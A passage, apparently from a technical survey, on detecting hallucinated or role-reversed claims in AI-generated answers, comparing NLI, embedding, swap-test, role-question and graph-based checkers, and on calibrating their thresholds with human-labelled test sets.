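The 82% for the old GPT-4o probably understates what current language models can do. Scores also depend on model size and prompting. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters and three Mistral models, none of them yet trained to follow instructions. The models did poorly on HANS without examples in the prompt. One example helped considerably, the gains levelled off at around ten examples, and larger models generally did better. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch, and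 after two trillion tokens of text it was still no better than guessing on HANS. They found almost no HANS material in the training data, so the good scores are unlikely to come from memorised answers.

A general NLI score is a poor substitute for a test like HANS, even for the newest models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, shuffled the words within each text and asked models for a verdict anyway. They measured how much of its lead over guessing each model kept:

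share kept = (score on shuffled text − chance) / (score on normal text − chance)

With the words shuffled, four open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters kept between 32 and 52% of their lead over guessing on MNLI. Guessing would score 33%, so a model that normally scores 89% and keeps half its lead still scores 61%. A shuffled sentence doesn't show who bought a company from whom, so the model must get many of these pairs right from other clues, such as a word like "never" in the hypothesis, which often accompanies a contradiction in MNLI. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models, the four models kept at most 27% of their lead.

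The same models can judge pairs correctly when such clues are missing. The researchers tested eight language models on 148 new pairs that two other models had written without the best-known clues, and all eight scored between 93% and 98%. Those pairs did not specifically test reversals, and most had been checked by only one person. The scores are consistent both with models that track who did what to whom well and with models that do so only when a pair has no easier clue.

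HANS is also easier than real use in one respect, because its sentences are short and contain little except the relation. A real answer might include the claim that Norvik bought the cheese unit from Halden Foods for $40 million in March 2024. The price, the date and both names match the source, but the buyer and seller are swapped. Verifiers can miss an error surrounded by correct details, as happened with the reversed gene effect in *CREDENCE*.

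### How embedding models see a reversal

An embedding model converts each text into a vector separately, so it can detect a reversal only if the two vectors differ enough. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) measures how often they do. Its program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes the graph, and writes a new sentence from the result. For example, swapping the animals in "The snake bites the tiger" gives "The tiger bites the snake". An embedding model fails the test if it places the altered sentence at least as close to the original as it places a true paraphrase.

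| Change to the sentence | Share of cases that misled the model |
|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | 30.96% |
| Negation added | 29.17% |
| Roles swapped | 20.84% |
| Detail removed | 10.33% |
| Word replaced by a more general one | 8.69% |

The figures cover 29 embedding models and about 2,070 role swaps. The models get about one in five swaps wrong, while guessing would get half wrong. Scores depend heavily on how the paraphrases are worded. When the paraphrases shared most of their words with the original, 20 of the 29 models scored above 0.9 on a combined measure covering all five changes, where 1 is perfect. With freer paraphrases by ChatGPT, the best model scored 0.80 and the worst 0.34.

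The 20.84% is only a rough guide to reversals of who did what to whom. The program swapped two parts of the graph at random, not always the doer and the target. It kept an altered sentence only if an NLI model classified it as a contradiction with more than 90% confidence. This filter removes harmless swaps, such as those with "met", but it also removes any reversal the NLI model missed, and those may be the hardest ones. Two people each checked 200 of the remaining pairs and found that the meaning had changed in 98 to 100% of them.

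Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, looked for the cause inside language models. They compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a passive that means the same, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and a reversal, "The author saved the lawyer". In all four models tested (BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon), the vector for the reversal was closer to the original's than the passive's was. The 117 people who rated such pairs judged the passive closer, and they found the reversal about as different from the original as a sentence that also changed the wording and the grammar.

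Word overlap may explain part of this result, because the reversal uses the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". A second experiment used twelve sentence patterns, including "It was the man who gave the woman the milk". Sentences with more similar grammar had more similar vectors, whether or not the same person did the giving.

Denning and colleagues then checked whether the models recorded the roles in a small part of the vector that the overall comparison would miss. They trained a simple classifier to look for such a part and found little sign of one. But some of BERT's attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on the others, did distinguish the giver from the receiver across different patterns. BERT was the only model whose heads they could test this way. It appears to compute the roles while processing a sentence, but little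 of that information reaches the vector. A verifier that processes the source and the claim together may be able to use it, but a cosine between two finished vectors cannot.

The four models date from 2018 to 2023. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) studied somewhat newer ones (Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1). Each model read lists of facts such as "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David." and then a question such as whom Carol loves. Zhou examined the model's internal state at the end of the question. Between 65 and 82% of the variation in that state across questions depended on which fact the question was about and which side of the relation it asked for. These models therefore keep the two roles apart when a question requires it. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because Denning and colleagues measured the vector of a sentence without asking a question about it.

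### A guard that approved the opposite instruction

The guard that Frias audited is a working product with this weakness. It missed all 56 broken instructions and let "withhold the study drug" become "administer the study drug". It did worse on some kinds of change than on others. The table gives its AUROC on two sets of rewrites. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a lower value means the guard tended to rate faithful rewrites as more suspicious than broken ones.

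| Change | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" becomes "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Condition deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

These are mostly changes of polarity, obligation and quantity, and none of the four classes swaps the participants. The audit is therefore indirect evidence about reversals, and *Sentence Smith* gives better evidence of how often an embedding model fails to detect them. The mechanism Frias describes should still apply, because a pure swap replaces no words.

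When word overlap was held equal, the best embedding models could distinguish reversals from paraphrases, but the model inside the guard scored close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other. Better models did not fix the method, because the best threshold shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on how many words the two texts shared. When Frias tested nine model configurations at five thresholds taken from real software and published advice, balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.70, and the median was 0.525.

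The audit included an answer checker from LlamaIndex, a widely used toolkit for building systems that answer from documents. The checker accepts an answer if its similarity to a reference is at least 0.8. On Frias's test pairs, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model.

Replacing the cosine with an NLI classifier seemed to work at first, with an AUROC of 0.831 on the first set of rewrites. The AUROC fell to 0.533 on a second set, written separately. That set had only 30 broken rewrites and 10 faithful ones, so the true value could lie anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71. One person labelled all the material, and the second set came from a separate session of the same project, not from an independent author. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the gap between the two sets is a reason not to trust a repair that someone has tested only on their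 own examples.

Frias also read the test suites of four of these components. None of the suites contained a pair of texts with similar wording and opposite meanings, so a component could pass every test without its developers seeing the fault.

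## Checks that test the direction of a relation

The source is again "Norvik sold its cheese unit to Halden Foods for $40 million in March 2024". In answer A, Halden Foods bought the unit from Norvik, and in answer B, Norvik bought it from Halden Foods. A verifier can accept answer B just because it names the right companies and the right unit. Several checks target the direction of the sale. A swap test exchanges the two companies in the claim and compares the scores. Role questions use the source to establish who bought and who sold. A structural comparison turns the source and the claim into triples or graphs that record each company's part.

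### Scoring a claim and its reversed twin

The swap test gives the verifier the claim and also a twin, in which the two participants have traded places. If E is the entailment score, then

gap = E(source, claim) − E(source, twin)

A and B are each other's twins. These invented scores show how two verifiers might judge them.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Gap when checking A | Gap when checking B |
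|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier that follows the roles | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.93 | −0.93 |
| Verifier that matches words | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

A large positive gap supports the claim. A large negative gap is stronger evidence of a reversal than a low score alone, because it means that the source supports the opposite claim. Two high scores suggest that the verifier is matching words, so the user should not rely on its verdict, even though B's 0.92 would pass most thresholds. Two low scores suggest another problem, such as a wrong price or an event missing from the source.

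The procedure comes from minimal-pair testing, in which researchers change one feature of a sentence and see whether a model's output changes. McCoy and colleagues graded models this way with the HANS dataset. Using such pairs to check individual answers is an adaptation with unknown error rates.

High scores for both a claim and its twin, the same claim with the subject and object swapped, can also be correct. Some relations, such as "met", hold in both directions, and a source can report that two companies sued each other. A checker could try to identify relations like "met" by testing whether the claim entails its twin, but a verifier that matches words would accept every pair, so a different model or a list of such verbs is safer.

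A program can write the twin. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of translation errors, uses a parser to find a verb's subject and object, then swaps them, so "The manager contacted the client" becomes "The client contacted the manager". It skips pronouns because swapping them produces obvious grammatical errors. But swapping subject and object fails on A. The grammatical object of "bought" is the cheese unit, so the twin would be "The cheese unit bought Halden Foods from Norvik". A verifier can reject that as absurd without checking who the seller was. The program has to swap two participants that could plausibly take each other's role, which in A are the two companies.

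A language model can pick the right participants to swap if the prompt explains how to choose them. *BEiTScore* (2026) uses a prompt that generates wrong picture captions by swapping agents and objects, but one of the prompt's examples is implausible, with a book holding a woman. The prompt also tells the model to return the caption unchanged if no fluent swap exists. A checker that copies this instruction must test whether the twin differs from the claim, because an unchanged sentence gives a gap of zero, which looks like a failure by the verifier.

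### Asking who bought and who sold

For role questions, a reader model gets the source without the answer and replies to one question about each part in the event.

| Question | Reply from the source | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bought the cheese unit? | Halden Foods | Halden Foods | Norvik |
| Who sold the cheese unit? | Norvik | Norvik | Halden Foods |

A matches both replies and B matches neither. B also swaps the two names, which distinguishes a reversal from other errors. If the answer had named a third company as the buyer, only the first question would have failed. This distinction is especially useful for verbs such as "sued", where a classifier may label a reversal only "not supported".

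The questions should mention the event and the unit but neither company. "Who bought the unit from Halden Foods?" would repeat B's mistake of treating Halden Foods as the seller.

Asking both questions also exposes a weak reader model. A model that returns the first company in the source would answer "Norvik" to both. B would pass if the user asked only the buyer question, but the second answer lets the user see that the model has named Norvik as both buyer and seller.

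The checker also has to identify each company's role in the answer. *CLATTER* (2025) includes a comparison method in which a model writes questions from the claim, answers them from both the claim and the source, and compares the answers. This suits role questions because the reader model interprets both "bought from" and "sold to", so no program has to match the verbs. The claim and the source should go in separate requests so that the claim can't influence how the model reads the source.

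### Turning sentences into triples and graphs

A structural check extracts each relation as a triple of subject, relation and object, directed from the subject to the object.

| Text | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Norvik | sold the cheese unit to | Halden Foods |
| A | Halden Foods | bought the cheese unit from | Norvik |
| B | Norvik | bought the cheese unit from | Halden Foods |

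B's arrow points the same way as the source's, and A's is reversed. A program that compares the endpoints and treats buying and selling as similar relations would accept B and reject A. To avoid this, the program has to convert both verbs into one event with named roles, such as buyer and seller.

| Text | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Norvik | Halden Foods |
| A | Norvik | Halden Foods |
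| B | Halden Foods | Norvik |

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that writes the meaning of a sentence as a graph, helps a program compare the direction of relations. "Norvik sold the unit" and "The unit was sold by Norvik" have the same AMR graph, so the program does not mistake the passive for a reversed relation. But AMR has separate entries for "buy" and "sell". The doer is the buyer in one and the seller in the other, so the program still needs a rule that connects the two entries.

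### Judging one grammatical link at a time

An early method, from Goyal and Durrett's *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020), avoids matching two structures by splitting only the claim into dependency arcs. These are labelled links between two words, such as the link marking "Norvik" as the subject of "bought". A model then takes the source and the claim together as input and predicts whether the source supports each arc.

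B has four main arcs. The source supports the unit as the thing bought and "cheese" as a description of the unit, but not Norvik as the buyer or Halden Foods as the seller. The score for the claim is the average of its arc scores, so with perfect judgments A would score 1 and B 0.5. In principle, one unsupported arc makes a claim unfaithful, but Goyal and Durrett found the lowest arc score too unstable to use. Since an average can hide an error, it helps to check the arcs separately.

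On 373 pairs of summary sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect sentence, the model preferred the correct sentence 83.6% of the time. The same base model trained on MNLI did so 82.0% of the time, and people 83.9%. The advantage of judging arcs over judging whole sentences was larger when both approaches used similar amounts of data from the same collection. With paraphrase data, judging arcs gave 83.6% and judging whole sentences 73.9%. With MNLI data, the figures were 78.5% and 68.8%.

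Goyal and Durrett show examples in which a sentence's only error is a wrong subject and object and the model detects it, but they don't report accuracy on reversals separately. The closest measurement is a test in which a program randomly swapped words of the same part of speech, which sometimes reverses the subject and object. The model judged 90.2% of the dependency arcs in this test correctly, without having trained on such swaps.

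### HalluGraph

A recent method for legal documents compares directed triples from both texts. Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, use a language model to extract the triples and then calculate two shares:

EG = (entities in the answer that also occur in the source or question) / (all entities in the answer)

RP = (relations in the answer that match one in the source or question) / (all relations in the answer)

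A relation matches if it has the same endpoints and a compatible label. The final score weights entity grounding (EG) at about 0.7 and relation preservation (RP) at the remaining 0.3.

These weights penalise a reversal less than a wrong name. Every entity in B occurs in the source, so its EG is 1, and B scores 0.7 even if the program correctly rejects the relation. An answer in which an invented company, Brelund Dairy, bought the cheese unit from Norvik has only two of its three entities in the source, so it scores 0.7 × 2/3, or 0.47. A may also score only 0.7 if the program fails to match Halden's purchase with Norvik's sale as the same transaction.

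Noël and colleagues tested the method on over 1,100 question-answer pairs about leases and court opinions. They made the wrong answers by substituting names and adding logical contradictions, such as inconsistent calculations. The method's average AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for an NLI model. They argue that the method guards against swapping landlord and tenant in a payment obligation, but they report no separate result for that error.

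In the ablation, entity grounding alone had an AUROC of 0.87, relation preservation alone had 0.65, and the combination had 0.89. Only relation preservation can detect a pure reversal, so its much lower score gives reason to doubt that the method detects reversals well.

The method also needs long texts with many names. On TruthfulQA, where the texts averaged 85 words, more than 70% of cases produced empty or nearly empty graphs, and the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing. On contracts with convoluted clauses, the AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.85 because the extraction step missed entities.

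*KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) also compares triples and adds a written explanation of any conflict it finds. The program looks for two triples that agree in two elements and differ in the third, such as one that gives Paris as the capital of France and another that gives Rome. This rule can miss a reversal, such as "Halden sued Norvik" in the source and "Norvik sued Halden" in the answer, because the two triples match only in the verb. Haskins and Adams report balanced accuracies of 76.1% and 71.1% on two sets of news summaries, with a threshold chosen separately for each set. They did not test reversals separately.

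### Classifying meaning graphs

Other methods train a neural network to compare AMR graphs. *FactGraph* (Ribeiro, Liu and colleagues, 2022) encodes the graphs, including the direction of each link, alongside the text. On 300 development examples, balanced accuracy was 77.7% with graphs alone, 88.4% with text alone and 91.2% with both. Adding the graphs to the text raised accuracy by 2.8 points, or about eight examples. AMR leaves out verb tense, so a graph alone can't distinguish "Halden bought the unit" from "Halden will buy the unit". Ribeiro and colleagues examined broad types of error but did not measure reversals separately.

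*Graph Alignment Topology as an Inductive Bias for Grounding Detection* (Landes, Herur and colleagues, May 2026) extends the idea by joining the two graphs. The program builds an AMR graph for the source and one for the answer, then links nodes with similar meanings and surroundings. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links, uses the combined graph to classify the answer as supported or unsupported.

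They trained a separate model for each of four benchmarks. On MedHallu, a set of medical answers, the F1 for hallucinated answers was 89.2%, compared with 87.7% for the older GPT-4o. On HDM-Bench, it was 85.0%, compared with 73.6% for the best competing method. But 76% of the HDM-Bench answers are hallucinated, so a program that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 86.4%.

To test whether the network uses the structure, Landes and colleagues deleted some of the links between the two graphs and rerouted others. Deleting links lowered F1, and rerouting them lowered it less. When they rebuilt the graphs with similar changes, the scores rose and fell irregularly. None of these experiments swapped the doer and the target within an answer.

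This design could have particular trouble with reversals. Role information helps determine the links between the graphs, but the node features in the network's input do not include whether a participant is the doer or the target. High scores on the four benchmarks therefore do not show that the network can tell A from B.

### When the extracted structure is wrong

Any structural check can fail if the extraction step gets the participants wrong. *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) found that exact text matching flagged many correct subjects as invented, often because the extraction step had replaced a pronoun with the company's name. Comparing meanings removed most of these false alarms, but subjects still had more errors than objects. Objects are often amounts or dates that a model can copy word for word. The subject often identifies who did something, so a direction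 check relies heavily on the less reliable part of the triple.

A relation can also be spread over several sentences. A source might read, "Norvik put its cheese unit up for auction. Halden Foods made the highest bid, and the board accepted it." Neither sentence alone states that Norvik sold the unit to Halden Foods. FactGraph builds a separate graph for each source sentence, so none of its graphs would contain the whole sale. A triple extractor that works one sentence at a time could also miss the sale, and the checker would then flag A.

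A reader model that receives both sentences can still answer the two role questions, and a person can easily check its answers, so role questions are a sensible first choice for checking a few important claims. The swap test is more practical when a verifier already scores every claim, because it adds only one score for each claim about two participants. There is still little evidence that structural comparison catches reversals.

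### Graphs built from similarity scores

Some graph methods do not record roles. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) links the question, the retrieved passages and the sentences of the answer wherever the cosine between their vectors is at least 0.4. The links have no direction and each node is a whole passage or sentence, so B would probably connect to its source about as well as A does.

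Shen applied this to 5,767 answers by six models, with 875 set aside for testing. Hallucinated answers were expected to have weaker connections to the evidence. They did for the three Llama 2 models, but for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B they had stronger connections than the faithful answers. For all six models together, the AUROC was 0.556, barely above the 0.5 that guessing would give.

Shen's explanation is that the Llama models drift from the passages' wording when they hallucinate, while the GPT models stay close to it. For example, one GPT-4 answer about cleaning a laptop keyboard added an unsupported step and still got the maximum score of 1.00. The explanation fits other studies' findings about embeddings, but the evidence for a split between model families is weak. GPT-4 hallucinated in only 4.4% of its answers, so its 146 test answers probably contain six or seven hallucinations.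 The split also disappeared when Shen raised the threshold to 0.6 or 0.7, with faithful answers scoring higher on average for all six models. Either way, a user can't rely on a signal whose direction changes with the model or the threshold.

### Training on reversed examples

If a verifier fails the swap test, its developer can train it on claims with reversed roles. *AMRFact* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) generates such claims by converting correct summaries into AMR graphs, altering the graphs and turning them back into sentences. One alteration swaps the doer and the target of a randomly chosen verb. Others substitute names, add negations, or reverse the order or cause of events.

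When trained on every type of altered example, the model had an average balanced accuracy of 68.2% on two sets of news summaries. Without the examples of wrong entities, it had 66.5%. Those examples include both role swaps and substituted names, so the result doesn't show how much the role swaps contributed. Accuracy fell further, to 63.4%, when the training left out errors in the order or cause of events, although they made up only 3.7% of the altered examples. These errors are reversals too, such as a lawsuit that comes before a cancellation in the source and after it in the summary.

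Some swaps, such as exchanging the subject and object of "met", do not change the meaning, and training on them as errors would teach the model to reject true claims. Qiu and colleagues therefore discard an altered summary if an NLI model gives it an entailment score above 0.9 against the original. They also discard summaries that differ too much from the article. Without these filters, accuracy fell to 61.1%. But the NLI model was trained on MNLI, which can teach a model to rely on matching words. It may accept real reversals as entailed, and the filter would remove the examples that the verifier most needs.

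Training only on swaps can make a verifier reject almost any change in wording. When Goyal and Durrett trained a version of their model only on sentences with swapped words, it judged 98.5% of arcs correctly in new sentences with swaps but only 29.6% in sentences with synonyms. Such a verifier might reject A along with B because A has "bought" where the source has "sold". Training on errors made by a paraphrasing model was a better compromise, with 90.2% on swaps and 82.9% on synonyms.

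It also matters whether the training examples alter the claim or the source. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on claims whose numbers they had altered, leaving the evidence unchanged. Accuracy on originally true claims that an alteration had made false rose from 62.8% to 97.7%.

They then tested the model on VitaminC, where the claim stays the same but a number in the evidence changes. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on VitaminC, the share of VitaminC pairs with both verdicts correct, and the accuracy on QuanTemp, the source of the altered claims.

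| Training | VitaminC | VitaminC, both right | QuanTemp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 84.3% | not given |
| Altered claims | 78.4% | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| Altered evidence | 98.1% | 96.6% | 80.9% |
| Both | 98.3% | 97.2% | 98.2% |

Training on altered claims made the model worse at detecting changes in the evidence. In one typical error, it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million. It seemed to check only whether the two numbers were close. That check catches an altered number that is far from the original, but it doesn't work when the claim sets a limit.

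The study did not test reversed roles, but the same risk may apply to them. A safer training set would reverse the roles in the source as well as in the claim.

| Source | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Norvik sold the unit to Halden Foods. | Halden Foods bought the unit from Norvik. | entailed |
| Norvik sold the unit to Halden Foods. | Norvik bought the unit from Halden Foods. | contradicted |
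| Halden Foods sold the unit to Norvik. | Halden Foods bought the unit from Norvik. | contradicted |
| Halden Foods sold the unit to Norvik. | Norvik bought the unit from Halden Foods. | entailed |

Each source and each claim appears once with each label, so the model can't predict the label from either text alone. If half the examples in this set use the same verb in both texts, the entailed claims keep the source's name order as often as they reverse it, so the model can't predict the label from name order either. The set should include passive sentences with both labels so that the model doesn't learn, as BERT did, to reject them all.

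## Setting the threshold and measuring the checker's own errors

A checker returns a score, and the user has to choose the threshold for flagging an error. The right threshold depends on the user's documents and questions and on the model that writes the answers, so the user needs a test set from their own system rather than a published benchmark. The same test set shows how often the checker misses an error or raises a false alarm.

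### Building a test set from the system's own answers

The simplest design starts with a random sample of real answers. The checker splits them into claims as usual, and people label each claim entailed, contradicted or not supported without seeing the checker's verdict. The splitter, model and prompt must then stay fixed, since even rewording the prompt can change a verdict.

Contradicted and unsupported claims should be counted separately. Suppose the sample has 90 unsupported claims and 10 contradicted ones, and the checker misses five of the contradicted ones. Its overall recall is 95%, but its recall on contradicted claims is only 50%. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) uses a benchmark that also separates unsupported claims ("baseless information") from contradicted ones ("evident conflict"). The paper also warns that claims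 about one source share wording, so a classifier trained on some of them can recognise the rest. All claims about one document should therefore go in the same set, either training or test.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of a checker's recall. If the checker catches 24 of 30 unfaithful claims, its true recall could be from 63 to 90%. Catching 160 of 200 narrows the range to 74 to 85%. But if only 3% of claims are unfaithful, finding 200 of them requires labelling about 6,700 claims.

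Labeling every flagged claim but only a sample of the accepted ones takes less work than labeling them all. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) used this approach. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and GPT-4.1 mini checked the claims against European treatment guidelines in repeated runs. Of the 606 claims it flagged, 284 were real errors. A doctor then reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. The sample deliberately included extra doubtful claims, so the estimated error rate among accepted claims was lower, at 3.2%.

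Because the checker accepted 14,274 claims, an error rate of 3.2% means that about 452 errors probably got through, more than the 284 it caught. Its recall would be about 39%, though the uncertainty in the 3.2% allows anything from 23% to 75%. The paper's main result, that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, leaves out these missed errors because it counts only errors that the checker was still rejecting at the end.

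### People overlook single errors too

Asking annotators for one label per answer saves time. In *Averaging Bias* (August 2026), Zhang, Feng and Zhou tested whether such labels follow the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. They had five open-weight language models score every sentence in four collections of summaries, then compared the collections' existing labels with each summary's lowest sentence score, which represents the strict rule, and with its average score.

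On AggreFact-Other, which covers meetings, interviews and other material outside CNN and Daily Mail news, the labels correlated more strongly with the average than with the minimum for all five models. For the largest model, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.19. All five models classified a sentence as unfaithful in 40% of the summaries labelled faithful. An annotator checked 28 of those sentences and agreed that 22 were unfaithful.

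The other collections add less evidence. On two of them, the average did better for only three of the five models, and just 2% and 7% of the "faithful" summaries looked suspicious. The fourth, HaluEval, showed the largest gaps, but it is little help in judging annotators because its labels come from how the summaries were made. The good summaries came from an existing news dataset, and ChatGPT wrote the bad ones.

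The remedy is to ask people about each claim and have a program work out the label for the whole answer. The labeling method also affects the choice of checker. If an answer with a single error can still be labeled as supported, a checker that averages its scores will agree with the labels better than one that takes the lowest score. That may be part of the reason the mean beat the minimum by 13 points when HaluMap's developers compared the two on news summaries.

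### Matched pairs

A random sample of answers may contain few reversals, so the test set needs some written for it. Each pair should have a faithful rewording and a reversal that share the same number of words with the source, so that the checker can't tell them apart by word overlap. In these invented examples, the two claims in each row use exactly the same words.

| Source | Faithful rewording | Reversal |
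|---|---|---|
| Norvik sold its cheese unit to Halden Foods. | Halden Foods bought the cheese unit from Norvik. | Norvik bought the cheese unit from Halden Foods. |
| Norvik sued Halden Foods. | Halden Foods was sued by Norvik. | Norvik was sued by Halden Foods. |
| Norvik cancelled the sale after Halden sued. | Halden sued before Norvik cancelled the sale. | Norvik cancelled the sale before Halden sued. |

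A pair counts as correct only if the checker accepts the rewording and flags the reversal. A checker that ignores word order gives both claims the same verdict, so it gets half the claims right but none of the pairs. Random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right on average.

*BUMP* (2022) is a model for this kind of set. People made a small edit to each reference summary to introduce a single error. The metrics that best separated faithful summaries from unfaithful ones overall were not always the most consistent at scoring a reference summary above its edited version, so a checker should be tested on both.

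An answer's length can also indicate whether it is hallucinated. In the financial question-answering set in *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that using length alone to detect hallucinations often worked as well as or better than more sophisticated detectors.

A simple control is to hide the source and see whether the detector still works. Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, tested detectors that read a language model's internal states this way. On a set of wrong answers written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a detector given only the answer did nearly as well as one that also had the question and the source. On financial questions, the answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the detector's advantage over the baseline. A high score on such a test set therefore doesn't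 show that the detector compares the answer with the source.

### Choosing a threshold for a fixed recall

Conformal calibration uses labelled examples to set a threshold so that the checker misses no more than a chosen share of unfaithful claims on average. It works with any score, even a badly calibrated one. Here a higher score marks a claim as more likely to be unfaithful.

1. Choose the share of unfaithful claims that the checker may miss, α. For a recall of 90%, α is 0.10.
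2. Collect *n* unfaithful claims with human labels, score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate k = (n + 1) × α, rounded down. The threshold is the *k*th lowest score.
4. Flag every new claim whose score is at or above the threshold.

With 99 unfaithful claims, *k* is 100 × 0.10 = 10. If the tenth-lowest score is 0.35, the checker flags every claim that scores 0.35 or higher. A new unfaithful claim is equally likely to fall at any position among the 99, so it has at most a 10% chance of ranking below the tenth.

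The guarantee assumes that new claims come from the same process as the labelled ones. It also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so with one particular set of 99 claims, the true miss rate will usually lie between about 5 and 17%. For a recall of 95%, the method needs at least 19 unfaithful claims, and with only 19, the threshold is the lowest of their scores. Contradicted and unsupported claims should be calibrated separately, because the method can meet a pooled target while missing many claims of the rarer kind.

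The procedure does not limit false alarms, so the user also has to apply the threshold to claims labelled as faithful and count how many the checker flags.

### Testing the conclusion of "The Semantic Illusion"

Sinha used this method in *The Semantic Illusion* (December 2025), with a target recall of 95% for whole answers. The score averaged three measures: the embedding distance between answer and source, the lack of entailment for the answer's least supported sentence, and the share of the answer's words with no close match in the source.

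| Test set | Origin of the errors | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50.0% |
| RAGTruth | answers from documents by six models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

Recall was close to the target every time. On HaluEval, two other methods raised fewer false alarms. An ensemble of two NLI models had a false positive rate of 57% at 93.2% recall, and GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, had a rate of 7% at 67.0% recall. Sinha concludes that similarity and entailment scores can't detect plausible errors, while a model that reasons can.

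A score with no information would flag about 95% of faithful answers at 95% recall, so the 100% on HaluEval is worse than chance. The way HaluEval was built probably explains why. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write two plausible wrong answers and pick the more plausible one. The right answers came from an existing dataset and can be a single word, such as "Conservative" where the wrong answer is "Labour Party".

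*Chainpoll* (2023) measured answer lengths in HaluEval's question-answering set. Wrong answers average 66 characters and right ones 14, and 90% of the right answers but 5% of the wrong ones are under 25 characters. A rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore have a recall of about 95% and a false positive rate of about 10%, without using the source. If Sinha used this part of HaluEval, as seems likely from the description, that rule would beat every similarity and entailment method in the comparison.

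Sinha's score would also make many correct answers look suspicious because they are short. The NLI model received the answer without its question, and a source can't entail a bare name, and the embedding of one word is unlikely to be close to that of a long passage.

The NLI model in the main score was BART-large-MNLI, an old classifier trained on MNLI, a dataset known to teach models to rely on shared words. A newer verifier, the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck, does better. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports that it had an AUROC of 0.81 on HaluEval's questions but only 0.63 on RAGTruth's. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a similar pattern with five detectors. All had an F1 above 0.8 on HaluEval, and one trained for the task reached 0.996, but none reached 0.7 on errors that models had made, without being told to, while answering from documents.

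HaluEval is therefore closer to an artificial test than to the "real" one Sinha considers it. The RAGTruth result is more worrying, although it is based on only 65 faithful answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from 77% to 95%.

The comparison with GPT-4o-mini is also uneven, because the judge missed a third of the errors. Sinha estimated the embedding method's false positive rate at the judge's lower recall, but didn't do the same for the NLI ensemble, the strongest rival. The judge's balanced accuracy is 80%, against 68% for the ensemble. It is probably the better checker, but by less than the false positive rates of 7% and 57% suggest. Sinha's warning against relying on swapped answers still holds.

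### When the guarantee breaks

The same method can filter an answer instead of flagging it. It deletes every claim whose support score falls below a cutoff, which is set so that all the remaining claims are correct in a chosen share of answers. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions.

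High targets often left an answer with no claims. The usual measure counts an empty answer as a success because it contains no false claim, so the researchers had to separately count the answers that still contained claims.

The guarantee also failed when the calibration data didn't match the answers being checked. When Chen and colleagues set the cutoff with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers by smaller models, accuracy could fall below the target, most of all in mathematics. Replacing some of the true claims with plausible false ones had a similar effect. Adding false claims to the calibration set helped only if there were enough of them, but that left many more answers empty.

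A user should therefore recalibrate after changing the splitter, the search step or the model that writes the answers. Different tasks may also need different thresholds. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) applied one threshold to three tasks in RAGTruth. That threshold flagged 49.6% of claims in answers to questions but 34.3% of claims in summaries. The median support score was 0.56 for the answers and 0.97 for the summaries.

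Chen and colleagues also found that a small entailment classifier that read the whole source did at least as well as prompted language models. They report that the language models used more than 100 times as much computation. Their estimates imply about 29 times as much for a single call to gpt-oss-20b, and about 150 times as much when the score is an average of five calls, as in many of their tests.

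### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

Suppose a system produces 1,000 claims, of which 30 are wrong, and the checker has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 wrong claims | 24 | 6 |
| 970 faithful claims | about 48 | about 922 |

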